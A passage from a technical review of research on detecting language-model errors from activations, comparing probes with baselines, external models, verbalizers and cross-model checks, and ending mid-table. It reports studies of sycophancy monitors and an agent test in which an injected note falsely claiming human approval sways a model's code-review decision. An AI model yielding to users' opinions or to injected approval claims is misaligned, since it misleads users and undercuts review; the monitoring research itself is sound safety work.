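Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran the standard experiment on four language models and ten datasets. They did not limit the length of the models' answers, so they had to choose where in each response to take the activations. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they used the activations at "Hartford", the word that determines whether the response is correct. Most earlier probes would have used the last word of the response or of the question. A second language model located the deciding words in each response.

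The table gives the AUROC for three of the datasets. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. Each cell gives the figure for Mistral-7b-instruct first, then the figure for Llama-3-8b-instruct.

| Signal | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four scores based on word probabilities | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
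| P(True), better of two versions | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Probe at the last word of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

On Winobias, the model's probabilities and its own estimate of P(True) are close to useless for detecting its errors, while a linear probe on the same model reaches 0.92 or 0.93. So the failures on Winobias are mostly activations-only. But part of the difference may come from the labels, because the probe learned from labeled answers and the model got no such training before estimating P(True).

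The probe at the end of the question is applied before the model has written anything, yet it still scores between 0.72 and 0.82. Orgad and colleagues take this early signal to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question. If they are right, a good part of an ordinary probe's AUROC comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

They also found that the probe could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which question difficulty cannot explain. In some cases it identified the correct answer even though the model usually gave an incorrect one. This is good evidence that activations can mark individual errors. The probe only scores answers that the model has already produced, so it cannot supply the right answer itself.

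A probe trained on one task generalized to another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, the probe did no better than word probabilities and sometimes did worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models encode several separate notions of truth.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang and colleagues asked which errors such probes find. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 12,293 unfinished sentences like the one about Obama's birthplace, and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete them. They sorted the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject of the sentence.

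The sorting relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information from earlier words to later ones. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the last word to the subject, here "Barack Obama", and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change and grows as they differ more. Blocking attention to the name changes the prediction a great deal if "Chicago" depends on a learned association with Obama, but changes it little if the model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it has learned nothing about her.

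Cheang and colleagues used the average shift among correct answers as the threshold. They classed wrong answers above it as *associated hallucinations* and those below it as *unassociated hallucinations*. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. This share was higher for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about seven in ten errors were still unassociated. Cheang and colleagues expect associated errors to matter more in practice than the overall count suggests, because people often ask about well-known subjects.

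For each kind of error, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each.

| What the detector receives | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last word to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
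| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All of the detectors detect unassociated errors well, but so does a count of page views, which uses no information from the model. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from recognizing obscure subjects. Page views and answer probability don't help detect associated errors, because the subject is just as famous as when the model is correct, and the model gives "Chicago" about as high a probability as a correct answer.

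Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer wrongly. This changes the weights, so the model is no longer frozen, but it shows whether training can find a pattern that wrong answers share. After training on questions that produced unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that produced associated errors about as often as those it had been answering correctly (28% and 29.5%). When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that produced them.

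### Whether overlap means that the information is absent

Cheang and colleagues conclude from these results that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether its answer is true. This seems right to me as a description of what common detectors pick up.

 It doesn't follow that the activations contain no information about associated errors.

The detectors' scores count against that reading. An AUROC of 0.69, averaged over five random splits of the data, is well above chance, but it may reveal little about whether an individual answer is correct. If LLaMA gets birthplaces wrong more often than official languages, a probe that detects only the type of fact will score above chance but won't separate wrong birthplaces from right ones. Testing the probe on birthplaces alone would show whether it detects errors or only the type of fact.

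Cheang and colleagues plotted the last-word activations with t-SNE, which maps points with thousands of coordinates onto two dimensions, and found associated errors mixed in with correct answers. However, two groups can look mixed on such a map even when a probe could separate them using all the coordinates. The last-word probe also used only the network's final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues often got their best results from middle to later layers, and from the answer itself. If the relevant features had to be combined, as in the example of the two signs, a more powerful probe would be needed, and 2,000 labelled answers may be too few to train it.

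The sorting method also makes detection harder, because it selects wrong answers that depend on the subject at least as strongly as correct answers do on average. A detector based on that dependence is therefore unlikely to tell the two apart. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention results partly reflect this selection. As independent support, they show that corrupting the activations at the subject or at the last word affects associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

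The results show that two fairly small models encode little about associated errors in the practical sense, because three common kinds of probe could extract little usable information about them. An engineer who relies on such a probe should expect it to miss many confident mistakes about famous people.

### Detectors that recognize the dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues found that a detector can also score well by recognizing the task. They studied RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that language models wrote from supplied material, with hallucinations marked by people. The models' three tasks were answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to structured data, 52% of its answers, and 46% of its summaries.

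A rule that flags every response to structured data and no others has an AUROC of 0.71. Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with ReDeEP, then the best published detector on this dataset, which combines the model's attention to the supplied material with a measure of how much its stored knowledge alters the prediction. The two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data, which is worse than chance. A linear probe on the activations could tell perfectly whether the prompt contained structured data, so a detector trained on the whole dataset could learn to recognize structured data instead of errors.

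Within single tasks, the activations still carried some information about errors, and a logistic regression on them scored between 0.64 and 0.69. But detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, all scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Training only on RAGTruth's questions didn't help, and the logistic regression then scored 0.51 on SQuAD.

These failures are stronger evidence about the detectors than about the model. A probe fitted on one dataset can fail on another because the model has no internal signal of its errors there, or because the signal is different. Orgad and colleagues found skill-specific signals, which makes the second explanation plausible. But the distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to monitor a new kind of task without labelled examples.

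### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

The rule based on the task shows what a probe has to beat before its score means much. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a general method. The *floor* is the score that simple features of the input already achieve, such as the words in a sentence. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's result becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

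$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applies this calculation to accuracy and $R^2$, but it can also be applied roughly to the AUROCs on RAGTruth. With the task rule as the floor and a ceiling of 1, the logistic regression's overall AUROC of 0.80 recovers about 29% of the headroom. The better version of ReDeEP recovers about 12%, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier falls slightly below the floor. If page views are the floor for LLaMA's unassociated errors, the best probe recovers a little under half of the headroom.

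The method gives mixed results when applied to published studies. One study reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and characters in the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg says, the accuracies neither show nor rule out that the model represents the attributes.

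Claims about truth held up better. On statements comparing the size of two numbers, a simple classifier using only word and character counts scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows little. When Garg trained the simple classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. Wording can't explain why published probes trained and tested the same way reached 0.97, which is 94% of the way from 0.49 to perfect accuracy.

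This is evidence of a signal for truth that carries over between subjects. However, those probes classified simple statements that researchers wrote, and the model presumably had the knowledge needed to classify most of them correctly. An error detector has to assess the model's own answers, and it is most needed when that knowledge is missing or misapplied. For example, a model can separate true translations from false ones and still represent "Obama was born in Chicago" as true.

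A probe's score can fall on new data because the ceiling is lower, even if the network still encodes as much of the available information. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the studies' true effects differ. When the test data changed, the score of a probe for a quantity that depends on this estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The exact ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about those differences. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. A lower ceiling can't explain the failures on SQuAD, where the passage, question and response together are normally enough to decide whether the response is right.

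A baseline that uses only word counts is a weak test because word counts capture little of the information in a text. A stricter comparison would use another model's activations on the same text.

### Asking the same model again

All of the probes so far use activations from a single response. An engineer can also run the frozen model again on the same question and compare the answers. A common measure is *semantic entropy*. The engineer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

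$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If ten answers about Obama's birthplace consist of five for Chicago, three for Honolulu and two for New York, the semantic entropy is about 1.03. If all ten are Chicago, it is zero, the same as if all ten were Honolulu. Semantic entropy therefore cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Cheang and colleagues report that methods based on consistency also struggle to separate associated errors from correct answers.

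Strictly speaking, repeated samples add no information, because the prompt and the weights already fix how likely each answer is. But they let a monitor estimate those likelihoods without adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of an answer, which would be infeasible. Rephrasing the question goes further, because it produces new activations and may bring out a fact that the original wording didn't. Both methods get more out of the same weights than one response reveals, so the monitor may catch an error that left no readable trace in the original activations.

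The extra computation doesn't always produce a better signal. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested how well various signals show whether Qwen3-4B can solve a maths problem. They scored the signals by macro F1, which averages performance over solvable and unsolvable problems and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. The lowest word probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with a fifth of the computation.

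In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a probe on the frozen model's activations for the question scored 0.71. When they trained the model itself to judge whether it could solve a problem, rewarding correct judgments, it scored 0.85 and lost none of its ability to solve problems. But the retrained model writes a short rationale before its decision, about 150 tokens (pieces of words) in total, and so does more computation per question than the probe. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the frozen model lacked the information.

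### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rephrasing to classify errors. They put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none does, they call it a *confabulation*, unless the model expresses uncertainty at least once, in which case they don't count it as a hallucination. With ten wordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in the other 2% the model expressed uncertainty.

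Adding one instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Many answers that had sounded confident therefore came from models that would admit uncertainty if invited to. But a single admission in any version is enough to change the label, so this doesn't show that the models reliably recognize their ignorance.

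The term "semantic illusion" suggests that the model has the right answer but fails to use it, and the test supports this only in part. Kim and colleagues checked that the new wordings gave no hints, but they could not rule out luck in the same way. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly in 17% of the 30 wordings and Llama in 13%. A model that guessed among seven plausible answers would be right about 14% of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 30 independent guesses, so some semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. The confabulation label is also uncertain because one more wording might produce the right answer, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that rephrasing can't reach.

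They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on these errors. Without the invitation to admit uncertainty, the seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about a third of both kinds of hallucination. With the invitation, they missed 50% of the few confabulations that remained and 36% of the semantic illusions, although results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty, and users need the least help noticing those answers.

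Unlike the other detectors, those that use internal signals found confabulations more often than semantic illusions, whatever the number of wordings. Cheang and colleagues classify errors differently, but in both studies internal signals were better at revealing errors from missing knowledge than errors from knowledge the model had but misapplied. Rephrasing helps most with misapplied knowledge, so it may complement internal signals.

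### Failure prediction in robots

Robots are a useful comparison because their failures often happen in view of a camera. A *vision-language-action model* converts camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had predicted these models' failures both from internal representations and from outside observation.

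In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) attached a failure detector to three frozen models of this kind. They ran each model thousands of times on 40 simulated tasks and labelled every moment of a run by whether the run ended in success. The detector is a network that adds less than 1% to the model's parameters. When the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged model try again. On the longest tasks, this reduced failures by 19% to 48%.

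The largest model, π0.5, failed 135 of the 2,772 new runs used to test the detector. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes, or about 108 correct warnings and 53 false alarms. Lowering the threshold raised the counts to about 130 correct warnings and 161 false alarms.

They also compared three inputs for the detector. The embeddings of the images and the instruction, before the main network processes them, gave an AUROC of 0.980. The processed representations gave 0.977, and adding the internal states of the part that generates movements gave 0.987. With only 135 failures, differences this small may well be due to chance. The main network's processing evidently did little to make failures easier to detect, but the detector has 17 million parameters and could have done some of that processing itself.

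*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes, which leave less room for this. The probes predicted a number that is 0 throughout a failed attempt and rises towards 1 as a successful one nears completion. On new attempts at familiar tasks, probes on π0.5 reached an $R^2$ of 0.74, and probes on OpenVLA, another robot model, reached 0.76. Elapsed time explained almost none of the variation. The π0.5 probe also correctly ranked about 92% of pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so its predictions did not depend only on the task or the time step.

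DINOv2 and CLIP, general image models never trained to control a robot, reached 0.69 and 0.67. Even a random projection, which involves no learning, reached 0.56. The robot models close only about 15% to 21% of the gap between DINOv2's score and the maximum of 1. They do carry a usable sign of failure, but most of it is also available from a good view of the scene.

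## Comparisons between a model's own activations and other readers of the same text

Error probes for language models need the same kind of check that general image models provided for the robot models. A probe may score well only because it has learned to recognize hard questions from cues in their text, without detecting any trace of an error in the model.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes cues of this kind. One is vague wording. If a question has several acceptable answers but the dataset lists only one, the grader will often mark the model wrong regardless of its knowledge, so a probe can learn to predict errors by recognising vague questions. Another cue is the question's subject area. A probe that relies on such cues may wrongly predict that a model has no knowledge of Lincoln. The paper proposes measuring the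 cues' total effect because researchers are unlikely to find them all by hand.

A more direct control is to train another reader of the same text on the same labels. A *self-probe* predicts a model's errors from that model's own activations, while an *external probe* predicts the same errors from the activations of a different model, which did not produce the answers. If the external probe does just as well, the self-probe's score is no evidence that the first model has private information about its errors.

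### Predicting one model's errors from another model

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They left out the supporting documents that normally come with HotpotQA, so the models had to answer from memory.

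Each model answered every question, and the researchers graded the answers. They then gave each model the questions alone and stored the activations at the last word from every fifth layer. For each target model, they trained one logistic regression on its own activations and others on its peers' activations to predict whether the target had answered correctly. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't answer questions. They averaged each AUROC over the layers.

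On the full factual test sets, the self-probes scored about 0.75 to 0.80, and the best external probes did as well for Llama and Qwen. Only Gemma's self-probe kept a small advantage of about 0.02. Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage probably reflects richer representations of the questions in general. In mathematics, no model's self-probe had an advantage, and even the embedding model matched the self-probes.

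This agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which trains a single predictor on the past answers of many models. The predictor outperformed strong baselines and transferred without further training to models from other families, where it beat predictors trained specifically on those models. This result is hard to explain if the signs of a model's errors are mostly found inside that model. Ashuach and colleagues read both this work and the work on question-side shortcuts as suggesting that language models have little or no private knowledge of their own correctness.

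### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this conclusion was premature, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A signal that predicts one model's success will therefore usually predict the other's.

This could hide private knowledge. Suppose that Gemma's activations reveal perfectly whether Gemma will be right, and that Llama's do the same for Llama. Out of 1,000 factual questions, the two models are both right or both wrong on 800. An external probe that uses Gemma's signal to predict whether Llama will be right is then correct 800 times, although it has no access to Llama. A probe on Llama's own activations is correct all 1,000 times, but this difference could easily vanish if the signals were noisier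 and both probes could also draw on the general difficulty of the questions.

The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, an external probe could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result and would have been right every time.

The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best external probe's, first on all questions and then on the disagreements. These figures come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another external reader.

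| Model whose errors the probes predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |

All nine differences on the disagreements favour the self-probe. Seven are statistically significant, and all nine were significant before the larger model was added to the comparison. On MATH, the corresponding differences were slightly negative, between −0.004 and −0.011.

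Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. That figure is a share of the headroom in Garg's method, which is the gap between the best external probe's score and a perfect score. It does not mean five points of AUROC or 5% more errors caught. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the headroom, so the headroom must be about 0.50, with the external probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation for the other eight cases gives self-probe scores between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raises the advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the self-probe stays below about 0.6. On the questions where private knowledge ought to matter most, a model's own activations are therefore only slightly better than guessing.

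The test also makes the external probe look worse than it would be in use. In the example with perfect signals, Gemma's signal is right about Llama on all 800 agreements and wrong on all 200 disagreements, so its AUROC on the disagreements alone would be zero. Any real signal of Gemma's own success has a weaker form of the same effect, which is why Llama's self-probe can be ahead on the disagreements but no better overall. The gap is still evidence of private information, because two probes that used only a question's difficulty and topic should do equally well on any subset. However, the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a self-probe would add in practice. The full test sets are a better guide to that, and on them a self-probe adds nothing for Llama or Qwen.

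An engineer could not pick out these questions in advance anyway, since doing so requires the right answers as well as both models' answers. (A visible difference between two models' answers can serve as an alarm without any probe.)

The layer-by-layer results support the view that the model's private information comes from memory. On factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage in the early layers. Its advantage became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and then grew with depth, as expected if it depends on whether this particular model has retrieved the fact. On MATH, the difference between self-probes and external probes stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the external probes were usually better, although any two of the three main models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of the 1,000 problems.

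Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can detect. This may be right, but they applied their probes only to the question. The models then wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working, and activations from before that working are unlikely to reveal a slip made partway through it. Orgad and colleagues' probes on mathematics were far more accurate at the answer than at the end of the question. A fair test of private knowledge in mathematics would compare the model's activations at the answer with another model's activations on the same written solution.

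A further experiment tested how much of the ordinary signal is familiarity with names and subjects. The researchers reduced each question to its nouns and named entities, put these into the sentence "This text discusses …", and trained self-probes on the result to predict whether the model answered the original question correctly. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" indicates a hard problem. On GSM1K, whose problems are about savings accounts and sums of money, they did no better than chance. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that page views alone predict many errors.

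### The same model in an altered context

Another model differs from the target in its weights, its training and how it represents text, so it's hard to tell which of these causes a gap between the two. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the context in which it processed the text. They tested whether a monitor needs the computations that produced the behaviour or can rely on a rerun of the same model on similar text.

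The main task concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A model reads an anecdote from an online forum and must say whether its writer was in the wrong. In one run, it gets only the anecdote and the question. In another, the user adds an opinion, such as that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the answer that the user favoured. The monitor sees only the run with the opinion and has to tell whether the model gave the same answer without it.

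Their monitor is a small set of extra weights that becomes active only after the conversation has ended, when a new message asks whether the answer would have changed without the hint. It reads more of the model than a linear probe does, because it can draw on the stored computations from every layer and every word. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. Nothing in the text revealed which they had done, but the monitors could learn to report it.

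They then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. In the *paraphrased* version, another language model reworded the anecdote. The *serialized* version kept every word but put the whole conversation into one user message with labels. The *system-prompted* version kept the words and layout but began with an instruction that the model was about to see a replay of an earlier conversation. Each monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

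The table gives the AUROC for four models. The first row comes from asking the model itself, without any training, whether its answer would have changed.

| What makes the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own untrained reply | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
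| Monitor, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computations gave the best result for every model, but they led the strongest altered version by just 0.004 to 0.014, and for Gemma-4-12B the 95% interval for the lead included zero. A lead of 0.014 means that, given one changed and one unchanged answer, the monitor ranks them correctly in 14 more pairs per thousand. Because the scores are already close to 1, this removes roughly 30% of the remaining ranking mistakes for Qwen3-32B. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the same monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of changed answers it catches with the share of its flags that are right, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

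The serialized version has all the words of the original run, so the small lead is a difference in usable information, and a more powerful monitor might remove it. The lead is also a narrower measure than the gap that Ashuach and colleagues found, because a rerun of the same model has the same weights and can repeat most of the original computation, whereas another model can't. High scores on altered text show that a monitor rarely needs the activations of one particular run, but not that an outsider without the model would do as well.

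Oldfield and colleagues ran the same test on a model acting as an agent. The model retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it, and an injected note claims that a human reviewer has already approved the change. The monitor must judge whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. The two larger models accepted or rejected nearly everything, so the test could use only the two smaller ones. The original computations outperformed the strongest altered version by 0.011 for Qwen3-14B and 0.009 for Gemma-4-12B.

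### Where the answer margin fails

The second row of the table uses much less of the original run than any monitor does. The *answer margin* is the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\log p(\text{other answer}) - \log p(\text{favoured answer}).$$

The hint probably changed the model's answer if the model picks the user's preferred answer with a probability of only 55%, whereas at 99% the model would probably have picked it without the hint. Two output probabilities are therefore enough for an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, and most of what the monitors detect in this task is already in the model's score.

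The margin is less dependable elsewhere. On the code task, it scored 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, while the monitor on the original run scored 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, it scored 0.82 and the monitor scored 0.80, but the difference is within the margin of error and this was the smallest dataset.

It also failed on the anecdotes, about one in seven, where rewording changed the label. The model had followed the hint under both wordings, so its answer without the hint must have depended on the wording. All of the predictors did worse on these anecdotes than on the rest, and the margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower. The monitors on the original run scored highest on them for every model, often with a larger lead than overall.

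Like the disagreements between models, these cases raise a concern about selection. A monitor trained on reworded anecdotes is at a disadvantage when the rewording changed the label in every test case. The serialized and system-prompted monitors read the original words, so the selection does not work against them in this way. The lead over those two is therefore better evidence that the original run contains something extra. The margin probably fails because it mostly measures how strongly the model favors the answer it gave with the hint, which is not very informative when its answer without the hint depends on small differences in wording.

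In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, the original run also helped a monitor predict, from the run without the opinion, whether adding the opinion would change the answer. The benefit therefore isn't limited to detecting when a model is already giving way to the opinion.

Both comparisons suggest that readers outside the original run, and often outside the model, can predict most of the failures that are predictable from these activations. The small remainder depends on the particular model or run, and is easiest to see in cases that shared difficulty and simple confidence scores do not explain.

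### Reading the text directly

An engineer can train a predictor on the text without access to any language model's activations. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared activations with strong representations of the text, though they predicted events in stories instead of errors. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

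At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events from the activations of the model writing the story. For comparison, a second predictor used an embedding of the same text, a list of 3,072 numbers from gemini-embedding-2, and a third used the average of the embeddings of successive passages. All three were scored by average precision, which is high when cases with a label rank above cases without it.

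For the next event, the activations beat both text embeddings in all four models, by 0.041 to 0.090. At two or more steps ahead, they no longer reliably beat both embeddings, though they still predicted events four or more steps ahead better than a constant guess. Without the text baseline, one might have taken these longer forecasts as evidence that the models had private plans for the story. Jung and colleagues also caution that although a linear predictor found information about the next event more easily in the activations, a better reader might find it in the text too.

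The advantage of using the model's own activations can be much larger when the model has already made the choice being predicted. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied Qwen3-8B in group conversations, where it had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. In a version trained to decide immediately, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, while a text-only predictor scored 0.621. In a version that reasons before deciding, a probe applied before the reasoning scored 0.664 and the text-only predictor scored 0.631, a difference well within the uncertainty. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

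Neither high score shows that a model can recognize its own errors. The version that decides immediately computes its decision from the probed activations, so a probe should predict that decision almost perfectly. In the reasoning version, as Mendi and Bent point out, a probe at the end may only recover what the model has just written, which a person could also read. Whether an answer is wrong also depends on facts outside the model, so activations can be used to predict that a model will answer "Chicago" much more reliably than to predict that "Chicago" is wrong.

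### Descriptions of activations in words

Some researchers who want more than a risk score use a second language model, called a *verbalizer*, to describe a target model's activations in words. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of ordinary text, along with a question about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such descriptions contain anything that the target's input does not.

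The first test used a standard benchmark, which asks for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. LIT, a method that trains the verbalizer for the purpose, was right 64% of the time on average with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given the original text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61% for LIT. Patchscopes, which needs no training, did worse than the text alone with both models.

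The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations in a middle layer. When they replaced the verbalizer with a model that read only these imperfect reconstructions, that model matched LIT's accuracy on most of the benchmark's tasks. A good score may therefore mean only that the activations preserve the input text. Pimentel and colleagues' result about information suggests this, but here a trained model recovered the text in practice.

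To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, both the people and their attributes, such as favourite foods, were made up. The target learned these facts, but neither method reported any of them correctly. In another version, the researchers shuffled realistic attributes among the people. The verbalizer's answers then fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. For example, if the target had learned that a man with an Italian name loves sushi, the verbalizer would tend to name an Italian food.

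When the researchers also taught the verbalizer the fantasy facts, it began to answer correctly. But it also gave correct answers when it read the activations of a target that had never learned them, with an accuracy of 12% to 50% depending on the attribute and the method. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were few possible values, but a faithful description of that target could not have contained the facts.

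These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and two methods, so they do not rule out better verbalizers. Oldfield and colleagues mention other experiments in which models explained their own activations better than outside models did, and recent ones in which access to activations did not improve prediction. In the fantasy test, the target model encoded facts that the verbalizer could not recover, so a verbalizer's failure to describe something is weak evidence that the target does not encode it.

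A verbalizer's own knowledge may help it detect errors. Suppose a model writes that Obama was born in Chicago, and an engineer asks the verbalizer whether the activations behind "Chicago" belong to a wrong answer. The verbalizer might answer correctly because it knows where Obama was born. In that case, the engineer could have gotten the same answer by showing it only the sentence.

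## Tests of monitors that bring evidence from outside the model

The simplest way to give a monitor knowledge of its own is to use a second language model. If the second model has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, it may catch the error in "Obama was born in Chicago" even when no method of reading the first model's activations could find a usable trace of the error. A monitor can also look up the birthplace in a document or, for other kinds of failure, run a program or wait for an outcome.

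### A second model's answer

An engineer can have the second model answer the same question and compare the two answers. The engineer can also run the second model on the first model's answer and measure how low a probability it assigns to the words. The second method is faster, because a model can process a finished text in one pass but generates its own answer one token at a time.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared both methods with signals from the base model, using no labelled answers. For an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ to a question $x$, they measure the second model's surprise by its perplexity,

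$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_2(a_t \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p_2$ is the second model's probability. The perplexity is 1 if the second model is certain of every token, and 20 if it gives each token a probability of 5%. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. The right year is 1941.

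The experiments used pairs drawn from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, tested on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the base model's errors, over pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the base model by over five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
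|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model: yes-or-no verdict on the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
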